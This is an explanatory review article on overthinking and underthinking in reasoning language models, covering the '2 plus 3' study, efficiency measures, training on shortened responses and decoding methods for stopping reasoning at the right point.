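# Overthinking and underthinking in reasoning language models

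## What reasoning models do, and what the two terms mean

A reasoning language model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Since late 2024, researchers have found that these models often overthink easy questions, which means they keep writing well after the answer has appeared. They have also found that the models often underthink hard questions, which means they drop a promising approach before it has led anywhere.

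A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and it produces them one at a time. A conventional chat model starts its answer at once, or after a few lines of working. A reasoning model first writes a trace, also called a chain of thought, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as a stream of synthetic text. The trace may hold calculations, checks, false starts and fresh attempts. Users could already get something similar from older models by adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, but a reasoning model does it without that instruction. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, see no obvious structural difference between the two kinds of model, since developers make reasoning models by training existing chat models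 further.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers: the model attempts a question, a simple program checks the result, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, in this way on the road to the reasoning model it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) its responses grew longer as its scores rose. (The design of the reward also affects length, for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning.)

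Long traces are expensive and slow, because every token takes computation and the user waits while the model writes. A model that is cheap per token can therefore be expensive to use. On the problems in *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% right, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. Researchers usually measure a model's effort by the number of tokens in its trace, and "effort" has that meaning from here on.

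### Overthinking, and two kinds of underthinking

Overthinking means generating tokens that do not improve the answer or that make it worse. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of overthinking, and it covered simple arithmetic among other tasks. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines the term similarly, as extra thought tokens that do not improve performance.

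Whether reasoning brings "no gain" depends on what it is compared with. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* compares the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On simple reasoning tasks, the mode helped most in models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so a trace that is useful to a small model can be unnecessary in a large one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes its comparison within a single trace. It looks for the minimum reasoning a question requires, then follows what happens when the model continues beyond it.

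Underthinking is the more troublesome word, because the literature uses it for two different things.

One is early abandonment, in which the model leaves a line of work that would have reached the answer, usually to start another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" in this sense after studying models on hard problems. *SteadyThought* (2026) formally defines early abandonment by dividing a response *y* into successive thoughts, *y* = (*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ), with a thought switch at each boundary, often marked by a word such as "alternatively". A thought *T*ᵢ is promising if it can lead to a correct answer. After a promising thought, the model can commit, carrying *T*ᵢ through to its end, or abandon it early by switching to *T*ᵢ₊₁. A response can be long and still fit this definition, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that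 wrong responses used 225% more tokens on average than correct ones.

In its other sense, underthinking means answering a hard question with less reasoning than it needs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for responses shorter than a correct answer requires. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to conventional models that write no separate reasoning trace. The two faults call for different remedies. A larger token allowance may help a model that stops too soon, but a model that keeps dropping good ideas may use the extra tokens to drop more of them.

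Surveys have not settled on what the two terms mean. Wang, Yu and colleagues define underthinking as abnormally short or skipped reasoning, and they discuss frequent thought switching under overthinking. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, also list poor exploration of promising paths as a pattern of overthinking. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of the reasoning through long traces, counts it as underthinking even when a model leaves a complete, correct solution to make another attempt. Most of the confusion seems to come from the overlap between the definitions. When a model abandons a line of reasoning that would have worked, the tokens it then wastes also count as overthinking. It helps to distinguish the decision to abandon a line of reasoning from the tokens spent afterwards.

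In an invented example that shows both faults, a model has to find the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 28 and a diagonal of 10. Within 80 tokens it works out that the two sides add up to 14. It then spends another 400 tokens confirming this five times, by halving 28, doubling 14 and so on. It uses Pythagoras to show that the squares of the sides add up to 100, and notes that squaring the sum of the sides would bring in their product, which is the area. One more line would finish the problem, since 14² = 196 = 100 + 2 × area, so the area is 48. Instead, the model writes "Alternatively" and switches to the angle of the diagonal. It gets confused in the trigonometry, tries some side lengths and settles on 7 by 7, accepting the diagonal of about 9.9 as close enough. It answers 49, after 2,000 tokens. The five confirmations are overthinking, and abandoning the squared sum too early is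 underthinking, even though the response used many times more tokens than the problem needed.

In the traces that *ARBOR* examines, models return to an abandoned branch in between a fifth and seven tenths of cases, depending on the task, and usually still reach the answer. In these cases, leaving the branch typically only lengthens the search. Leaving a finished correct solution is riskier, as between a sixth and a third of the failing responses had contained one.

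### Three meanings of proportion

The claim that a model should spend effort "in proportion to difficulty" can mean at least three things, and a model may satisfy one without satisfying another.

**Across questions**, it means that harder questions get more tokens than easier ones. This is the easiest version to test, since it needs only questions ranked by difficulty and a count of tokens. *OckBench* finds roughly this pattern in nine OpenAI reasoning settings, where token use generally rises as the share of correct answers falls. However, a model can follow this pattern and still use the wrong number of tokens on each question. For example, a model that uses 1,000 tokens on a sum and 3,000 on a competition problem has probably wasted most of the tokens it used on the sum.

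**Within one question**, a model uses extra tokens well when they go to attempts that can still succeed. The total token count does not show whether this happened, because a model can use 3,000 tokens to finish one sound argument or to start ten and finish none. Even the same word can have different effects at different points in a trace. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) follows the word "Wait" through a single response. At token 103 it introduces a mild and productive correction, while at token 1,273 it reopens a step that the model had already confirmed, which adds about 700 tokens. This trace was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how common either case is.

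When a model has a limited budget of *B* tokens for several questions, the best split puts tokens where they most improve its chances of answering correctly. Let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be its chance of answering question *i* correctly after *t* tokens. The best split maximizes the sum of the *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), where the *t*ᵢ add up to *B*. If every *p*ᵢ(*t*) curve flattens as *t* grows, then at the best split, one more token would raise the chance of a correct answer by the same amount for each question that receives tokens.

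This can contradict the rule across questions. A problem far beyond the model's ability has a curve that stays near zero, so under a tight budget the hardest question should get almost no tokens. *OckBench* finds that when models do not have to divide a budget among questions, their token use on problems they rarely solve varies widely and is often large. *OckBench* calls this overthinking, but a test of the rule across questions might count it as a success.

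### What trace length and difficulty labels can measure

All of these tests rest on two measurements, effort and difficulty, and both are weaker than they look.

Trace length measures how much text a model generates, which may not reflect how much useful computation it does. The text also may not be what produces the answer. Hu and colleagues review experiments on controlled synthetic tasks in which models answered correctly after invalid or irrelevant traces, and in which training on corrupted traces did little harm to performance.

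Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link between length and difficulty on problems where they knew exactly how much work each one required. They solved mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with A*, a standard search procedure, recorded every operation, and used the number of operations as the measure of difficulty. They then trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these records to write a search trace followed by a path. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly followed the length of the A* search. On mazes from other generators, the two lengths were only loosely related, and for one type they were unrelated. On 100 grids without walls, the simplest case, the model produced only 5 valid paths, and some of its traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens.

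Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. Their evidence is good for their own model, but that model learned only to imitate search records and never went through reinforcement learning on language tasks. The experiment shows that trace length can diverge from the computation a problem needs, but not how far the two diverge in a large commercial model.

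In larger models, too, a negative correlation between trace length and accuracy does not by itself show that long traces cause errors, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports coefficients between token count and accuracy from −0.63 to −0.95 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes its own negative correlations on puzzles to difficulty. It also finds almost no relation (*r* = −0.05) between token count and a reasoning-efficiency score computed from a graph of the steps and adjusted for the graph's size.

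One way to avoid this problem is to compare responses to the same question. Su and colleagues drew ten responses to each question from two small models of 1.5 billion parameters and ranked them by length. Accuracy was highest between the shortest and the fourth-shortest response, depending on the model and the test set, and declined among the longest. Another way is to compare traces of similar length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and found more unproductive self-reflection in incorrect traces than in correct ones of about the same length. The content of a trace therefore provides information about its correctness beyond what its length provides.

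Difficulty has no single measure either. Chen and colleagues use human labels, such as school grades and competition levels from 1 to 5. These labels have the advantage of not depending on the model being tested, but people and models may find different problems hard.

Su and colleagues call a question easy if all ten of the model's responses are correct and hard if none is. This fits the model better but is somewhat circular. As Su and colleagues point out, a long and muddled trace may itself cause the failure that makes a question count as hard. The "hard" label also covers both questions the model can almost answer and questions it has no chance of answering.

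The number of steps a problem requires, as in the maze experiment, is the most exact of these measures. It can be used only when someone can specify a procedure for solving the problem, and even then a model may take a shortcut or recall a solution without carrying out the steps.

The choice affects how one reads the evidence for underthinking by too little effort. Su and colleagues studied two small models on MATH, a set of competition problems. One of them averaged 5,846 tokens on questions that neither model ever solved, but 6,646 on questions that only it solved. Su and colleagues take such cases as a sign that models may fail to detect when a question is harder. However, a model that gave up early on problems it could not solve would produce the same pattern, and giving up early would be the right policy under a limited budget. Su and colleagues also capped these responses at 8,000 tokens.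 Because the averages are close to that limit, the cap probably cut many traces short, which would hide some of the extra effort on the hardest questions.

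## The "2 plus 3" study: many solutions to easy arithmetic

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published the study that introduced the term "overthinking" for reasoning models. They asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average than the conventional ones, or about twenty times as many, to reach the same answer.

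QwQ-32B-Preview (QwQ), a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, used 901 tokens and solved the problem 13 times. It stated the sum, broke it into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, set up an equation, converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic would change the result. Several of the 13 solutions repeated earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens and gave 11 solutions, using apples, fingers, a number line, and two oranges and three bananas.

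One trivial sum is weak evidence, so for their main experiment Chen and colleagues ran both models on three sets of ordinary problems. ASDIV has 2,305 elementary-school word problems, GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems that usually take several steps, and MATH500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions. They counted any stretch of a response that contains an explicit answer as a "solution", and used another model, Llama-3.3-70B, to separate the solutions. QwQ gave two to four solutions in 76% to 80% of its responses, and R1 did so in 59% to 63%.

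The first solution was usually enough. Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, which was only 38.7% of the response. (The summary that Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025 gives a lower figure, more than 85%.)

### Outcome and process efficiency

Chen and colleagues turned these observations into two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model uses up to its first correct answer, averaged over a test set of *N* questions:

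outcome efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *F*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ

*T*ᵢ is the total number of tokens in response *i*, and *F*ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor *σ*ᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution and 0 otherwise. QwQ's first solution to "2 plus 3" was correct and took 39 of the response's 901 tokens, or 4.3%.

Process efficiency ignores correctness and measures how much of the text tries something new:

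process efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ

*D*ᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions whose strategy has not appeared earlier in the same response. GPT-4o, a conventional model from OpenAI, grouped QwQ's 13 solutions by strategy and found seven strategies. Solutions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 12 each introduced a new one, and together they total 39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59 = 323 tokens. Process efficiency is therefore 323/901, or 35.8%. This score is generous because adding 2 and 3 in another number system receives full credit.

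| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency (%) | Process efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6 | 1.0 | 166 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| ASDIV | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3 | 1.0 | 213 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9 | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9 | 66.5 |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 92.6 | 1.0 | 220 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
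| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8 | 1.0 | 317 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8 | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9 | 62.0 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4 | 1.0 | 553 | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8 | 1.0 | 593 | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3 | 71.2 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0 | 66.2 |

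The two conventional models, Llama-3.3-70B and the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-72B, write one solution and stop. Their outcome efficiency therefore equals their accuracy by construction, however long that solution is. The measure doesn't count padding before the first answer as waste. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution was 1.7 times as long as Llama's whole response, and all of it counts as efficient.

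Counting failures as zero also mixes waste with difficulty. QwQ's outcome efficiency is lower on AIME24 (the 30 problems of AIME 2024), at 38.4%, than on elementary-school arithmetic, but it solved fewer than half of the AIME24 problems. Dividing outcome efficiency by accuracy roughly corrects for this. On questions that it got right, QwQ used about 43% of its tokens to reach the first correct answer on ASDIV, 56% on MATH500 and 82% on AIME24. (The true shares may be somewhat lower, because *σ*ᵢ also counts responses that contain a correct solution but end with a wrong one.) After this correction, the share of text that comes after the first correct answer is much larger on easy questions. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Price of a Second Thought* that evaluations based on token efficiency neglect how difficult the problems are.

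### Are easy questions stretched more than hard ones?

Both reasoning models wrote more tokens on harder problems, and token counts on MATH500 rose steadily through its five difficulty levels. The number of solutions mostly fell. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on MATH500 levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 on levels 4 and 5, while R1's average fell from 4.6 to 3.9. Token counts still rose because each solution was longer. Dividing tokens by solutions gives about 210 tokens per solution for QwQ on ASDIV and about 750 on MATH500.

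Chen and colleagues conclude that overthinking is worse on simple problems, and the solution counts and corrected efficiencies support this conclusion. Hu and colleagues cite the study for a stronger claim, that models write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. One way to test the first half of that claim is to measure how many times longer QwQ's response is than a conventional model's, using the conventional response as an estimate of how much text the question needs.

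| Test set | QwQ tokens | Multiple of Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple of Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 742 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 773 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| MATH500 | 2,408 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3,228 | not reported | 4.0 |
| AIME24 | 9,481 | not reported | 7.9 |

Against Llama, the multiplier is almost the same on the easiest set as on MATH500. Against Qwen2.5-Math, it rises with difficulty and is more than twice as large on AIME24 as on ASDIV. Neither column shows QwQ lengthening its answers more on easy questions than on hard ones, and the twentyfold gap on "2 plus 3" is far from typical, even for elementary-school problems. The multiplier depends on the comparison model, and both comparison models were trained differently from QwQ.

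*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, from the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind, makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same model with reasoning on and off, measuring length in words rather than tokens. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the study, reasoning made responses between 5.5 and 8.7 times longer on six sets of school problems, from first-grade ASDIV questions up to GSM8K. This ratio did not rise or fall steadily with difficulty. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also finds that output grows with difficulty by a similar relative amount in reasoning and non-reasoning models, though reasoning models start from a higher baseline.

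*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) has a better measure of how much work a question needs. In its main test, CogniLoad, the model reads a sequence of updates about several people and must give the final state of one of them. Because a program generates the puzzles, the researchers can count the conditions and updates that a solver has to process. They call this count the workload, and divide the number of tokens the model uses by it to get the model's overhead. Across 25 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mean overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per unit of work. The researchers also measured whether overhead grows with workload, but this explained much less of the difference between models. This suggests that wordy models mostly use more tokens per unit of work on small and large tasks alike.

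A model that lengthens every answer by the same factor can still use tokens badly. On ASDIV, QwQ used 575 more tokens per question than Llama and got 1.3 percentage points more right, or roughly 44,000 extra tokens for each extra correct answer. On MATH500, the differences were 1,855 tokens and 17.6 points, or about 10,500 extra tokens for each extra correct answer. These figures are crude because the two models differ in more than their reasoning, but they show the waste on easy questions better than relative length does. A conventional model already gets nearly all of those questions right, so the extra text can add little accuracy.

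### Training on shortened responses

Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce overthinking in QwQ by training it only on its own responses. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259, so the model could already solve these problems with about half the text.

Even the shortest responses contained 2.5 solutions on average, so the researchers cut them further. One version kept only the text up to the first correct solution. Another, called "FCS+Reflection", also kept the second correct solution to preserve some checking. A third kept solutions as long as they introduced new strategies. The researchers paired each shortened response with the longest sampled one and trained the model with SimPO, which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other.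 Training the model to imitate the shortest responses, without long ones for contrast, reduced MATH500 responses only slightly, from 2,408 to 2,360 tokens.

Training with FCS+Reflection had these effects:

| Test set | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 742 | 382 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| GSM8K | 773 | 417 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| MATH500 | 2,408 | 1,331 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
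| GPQA | 3,228 | 2,086 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| AIME24 | 9,481 | 5,155 | 46.7 | 43.3 |

On the first three sets, the model lost nearly half of its text and almost none of its accuracy. The drop on MATH500 amounts to one problem in 500. (Chen and colleagues' introduction gives the saving on MATH500 as 48.6%, but their results table puts it at 45%, and 48.6% is the figure for ASDIV.)

They also say that the method maintains performance on the hardest sets, but the AIME24 data are too limited to show this. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, which is a drop from 14 problems solved to 13 out of 30. This could easily be chance, but a real loss of several points could also go undetected with only 30 problems.

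Training also shortened responses by roughly similar proportions across benchmarks, with cuts of 49% on ASDIV, 46% on AIME24 and 35% on GPQA. The trained model still wrote 1.8 times as much as Qwen2.5-Math on ASDIV and 4.3 times as much on AIME24. Training therefore did little to shift effort from easy questions to hard ones. Later training methods, covered in the section on rewards, aim at that shift more directly.

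### Could the extra solutions be checks?

The obvious defence of QwQ is that its later solutions are verification. Outcome efficiency relies on the answer key, which the model does not have. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has wasted time only in hindsight. Chen and colleagues agree that later solutions mainly verify earlier ones. (Whether a model can tell that it is done is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

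The value of checking depends first on how often it corrects a wrong answer. If the first solution was right in over 92% of the responses that ever reached a correct answer, later solutions can have corrected a wrong first answer in at most 8% of them. That might still justify a second attempt on a test where a few points matter.

The models' use of the second attempt is harder to justify. Checking an answer by a different method can expose a misreading of the question, while repeating the same method mostly catches calculation errors. Chen and colleagues found that the second solution had only a 50% chance of introducing a new strategy. The third was more likely to do so, but new strategies became rarer again from the fourth solution on. On ASDIV, about 55% of QwQ's tokens came after the first correct answer, and about a third of all its tokens went to repeated strategies. If nearly all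 of the repetition came after the first correct answer, about three fifths of those later tokens repeated an earlier method.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of the extra solutions more directly by training the model to stop at the first correct one. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they trained it to keep one confirming solution as well, accuracy was 92.8%. This suggests that one check is useful but most further checks are not, although the two trained versions differ by only nine problems out of 500, and the comparison seems to rest on one training run for each.

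The solution counts on MATH500 are higher for easier problems, whereas sensible checking would be more frequent where mistakes are likely. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in a newer model by labelling each part of a trace as reading, exploring, verifying or another activity. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 55.89% of its tokens on verifying when it solved grade-school problems from GSM8K, far more than on olympiad problems, though the GSM8K sample had only 50 problems. The extra checking is partly justified because easy work takes fewer tokens to check. Another round takes QwQ roughly 200 tokens on ASDIV and several times that on MATH500, so a model might reasonably check a sum more often than a proof. But it is hard to justify four or five rounds on problems that conventional models get right 96% of the time in one.

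### Newer models and other subjects

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic, with freshly generated numbers so that the models could not have memorized the answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 78.9% right with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained from Phi-4 to reason at length, got 72.2% right with an average of 6,066. On one sample division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and verified the same correct result three times. Srivastava and colleagues also annotated about 5,000 responses by hand and found that the extra tokens added useful, checkable steps in only about 11% of traces.

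They take this as evidence that training on long reasoning causes overthinking and can reduce accuracy. Their table is more mixed, since the smaller Phi-4-mini improved from 54.6% to 70.2% in its reasoning version, using eleven times the tokens. Calling the tasks "basic" is also a little misleading, because some involve adding or sorting lists of up to 64 numbers, where writing out the steps may well help a small model.

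The widest survey of simple questions outside mathematics is *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, which covers 14 models and six domains. Some of its tasks require almost no reasoning, such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Longer reasoning apparently helps little when a model does not know the fact. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-235B-A22B's average output on SimpleQA grew from 39 words to 1,090, and its accuracy rose from 12.75% to 15%. Qwen3-32B's output grew from 48 words to 976, and its accuracy fell from 8.75% to 7.25%.

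The study's full title comes from questions such as "find the time 1000 days later", which its introduction treats as simple queries on which reasoning helps little or not at all. The researchers wrote date questions at five levels of difficulty. The first two levels give the interval in years, months and days, while the other three give it only in days, so the model has to account for leap years. In the table, "off" and "on" refer to the reasoning mode.

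| Interval to add to a date in February 1068 | Qwen3-32B accuracy (%), off → on | Qwen3-32B words, off → on | Qwen3-235B accuracy (%), off → on | Qwen3-235B words, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years and 1 month | 100.0 → 100.0 | 63 → 1,004 | 95.9 → 99.4 | 71 → 261 |
| 10 years and 21 days | 93.1 → 95.5 | 93 → 2,198 | 95.5 → 97.6 | 114 → 680 |
| 3,674 days | 17.6 → 82.7 | 377 → 3,993 | 32.2 → 52.5 | 309 → 2,486 |
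| 7,348 days | 12.2 → 80.6 | 335 → 4,002 | 14.6 → 47.8 | 335 → 2,844 |
| 11,022 days | 7.5 → 80.3 | 335 → 4,218 | 8.7 → 45.4 | 324 → 3,336 |

In the first row, Qwen3-32B clearly overthinks. It answers every question correctly without reasoning, and with reasoning it writes sixteen times as much to get the same score. From the third row on, the "so many days later" questions are not simple, and reasoning raises the model's accuracy by 65 points or more. The questions in the title are of this harder kind.

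The table also shows that the multiplier isn't constant. Qwen3-32B's responses grew by a factor of 16 to 24 on the easy levels and 11 to 13 on the hard ones, which is the disproportion that Hu and colleagues describe. Qwen3-235B's responses grew more on the hard levels, by a factor of about 10, compared with about 4 on the easy ones. The multiplier seems to depend on the model and the subject, so results from school arithmetic may not apply elsewhere.

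*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* attributes the 235B model's poor scores on the last three levels to a limit on what it can represent, beyond which more thinking is wasted. But the smaller Qwen3-14B reached 88% on the 3,674-day level, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The cause is more likely something about how the 235B model reasons, and the second half of the study supports this.

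For that part, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces from four large models into sub-thoughts, each of which had to propose an answer. Gemini also labelled each transition between sub-thoughts, for example as a verification, a correction or a backtrack. The researchers then drew each trace as a graph with one node for each distinct answer, merged the graphs of similar questions to look for common shapes, and found two.

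In the "Late Landing" pattern, early answers are nearly always wrong, and the model reaches the correct one at the end, then verifies it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B and two of the other models follow this pattern. Qwen3-235B is an "Explorer". It may find the correct answer at any stage, but it then tries alternatives and sometimes discards the correct answer.

The study therefore redefines overthinking as reasoning that continues after the accuracy gained from one more sub-thought has fallen below a threshold *ε*. On the 3,674-day questions, the researchers put this point at the end of the eighth sub-thought for both models. Stopping Qwen3-235B there gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% when it ran to its natural end. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was about one percentage point. The researchers chose *ε* for each model after looking at its results on these questions, so the figures probably overstate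 the method's benefit.

In real use the right answer isn't known in advance, so they also tried stopping a model once it had verified the same answer twice in a row. This halved the length of both models' responses. Qwen3-235B's accuracy improved to 62.2%, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Letting Qwen3-32B make a third check before stopping brought its accuracy back up to 80.2%, with responses still about 40% shorter than normal. Repeated checking can therefore be useful on questions this hard, at least for a model that tends to find the right answer late.

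There is less evidence from other subjects. Hu and colleagues describe work on questions that lack a necessary premise, where models often notice the gap early but keep doubting themselves and guessing what the user meant. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. More reasoning effort did not significantly change scores on the two simpler tests.

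Surplus text was still common in 2026 measurements. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) identifies the earliest step at which a model, if made to answer, would give the same answer it gives at the end. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. This range is similar to what Chen and colleagues found, but the measure differs because it counts these tokens even when the final answer is wrong.

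*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) probes the answers of six models at regular points in their traces and estimates how much of the reasoning is surplus and how much the surplus reduces accuracy. A larger share of surplus reasoning did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. The overthinking ratio was highest on MATH problems, at 78.8%, but the loss there was only 1.83 percentage points, compared with 16.98 points on GPQA, where the ratio was 61.4%.

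## Continuing after the correct answer has been reached

A model that keeps writing after it reaches the correct answer seems sometimes to waste only time and sometimes to replace the answer with a wrong one. In real use, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so any remedy depends on whether the model's own output contains a usable sign that the work is done.

### Can a model tell that it is done?

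Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that reasoning models can implicitly recognize when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. The researchers, most of them at Beihang University and ByteDance, begin with a measure they call the ratio of the first correct step. They treat each line of a trace as a step and divide the position of the first step that contains the correct answer by the total number of steps. The measure resembles outcome efficiency, but it counts steps instead of tokens and covers only correct responses.

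In one response, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452, checking and rewording what it already had. On MATH500, more than half of the correct responses from each of three models had a ratio below 1, meaning at least one step followed the answer. A single closing line that repeats the answer is enough to put a response below 1. The three models were R1-Distill-1.5B (a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs), DeepScaleR (the same model after further reinforcement learning) and Qwen3-8B. The more capable models did little better than the weakest one.

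A model might continue after reaching the correct answer because of the way its reasoning trace ends. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities. The trace ends only when sampling picks a special closing marker. If the marker and the word "Wait" are about equally likely at some point, whether the model stops or begins another check depends on chance.

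Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary sampling with a search that follows several traces in parallel. A search of width *m* keeps *m* unfinished traces and extends each by its 2*m* most likely next tokens, which gives 2*m*² candidates. It then keeps the *m* candidates with the highest average log-probability over the whole path:

Φ = (1/*k*) Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | question, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *k* is the number of tokens so far and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token. A high Φ means the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens all along the path. When the closing marker appears among the candidates, the search accepts that trace as finished and the model writes its answer.

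For comparison, the researchers ran a second search that ranks candidates only by the probability of the newest token. They also tried both searches with a stricter rule, which accepts the marker only if it is in the top half of the candidate next tokens. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-7B, which is in the same family as the 1.5B model, on 100 MATH500 problems.

| Method | Endings accepted | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
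|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | all | 84 | 3,419 |
| Search ranked by newest token | all | 79 | 2,129 |
| Search ranked by newest token | top half only | 89 | 2,609 |
| Search ranked by whole path | all | 92 | 2,609 |
| Search ranked by whole path | top half only | 91 | 2,632 |

The stricter rule greatly improves the newest-token search, because many of the endings that search finds are weak, but it makes almost no difference to the whole-path search. As Huang and colleagues widened the whole-path search, the closing marker consistently ranked first among candidate next tokens when it appeared. They conclude that models end high-confidence paths with high confidence, and that ordinary sampling often misses these paths.

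The 8-point gain over ordinary sampling probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers capped responses at 10,000 tokens in this test. With ordinary sampling and a limit of 32,768 tokens, R1-Distill-7B gets 91.6% on the full set of 500 problems, so some of its failures here may be long responses that were cut off. (The 100 problems may also have been harder than average.) But the cap can't explain the whole gain, because wider searches still gave shorter and more accurate responses when the researchers repeated the test on the two 1.5B models with the larger limit.

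It is also unclear how much "know" should cover. A closing marker that ranks first shows that the text so far reads like finished reasoning, but finished reasoning can be wrong. The whole-path search still gave 8 wrong answers in the 100-problem test, and a marker that consistently ranks first presumably did so after some of those too. The signal seems to indicate completeness more than correctness, which would make it more useful for cutting redundant checks than for protecting a correct answer from later revision.

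### Searching by steps, and training on the results

Extending traces one token at a time takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues built SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), which extends them a whole step at a time. For each of the *m* traces it keeps, SAGE samples 2*m* possible next steps, then keeps the *m* resulting traces with the highest average log-probability overall. It stops when one of the sampled steps ends with the closing marker. It doesn't check how highly the marker ranks, because the earlier experiment suggested this was unnecessary. On the 100 problems, SAGE matched the token-by-token search, with 92% accuracy and 2,655 tokens.

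SAGE mainly shortened responses on MATH500 and mainly raised accuracy on the harder competition problems of AMC23, which comes close to matching effort to difficulty. It also shortened the weaker model's responses more and raised the stronger model's accuracy more. However, SAGE has to write several steps for each one it keeps, and the reported lengths count only the finished responses, so the search by itself is unlikely to save computation.

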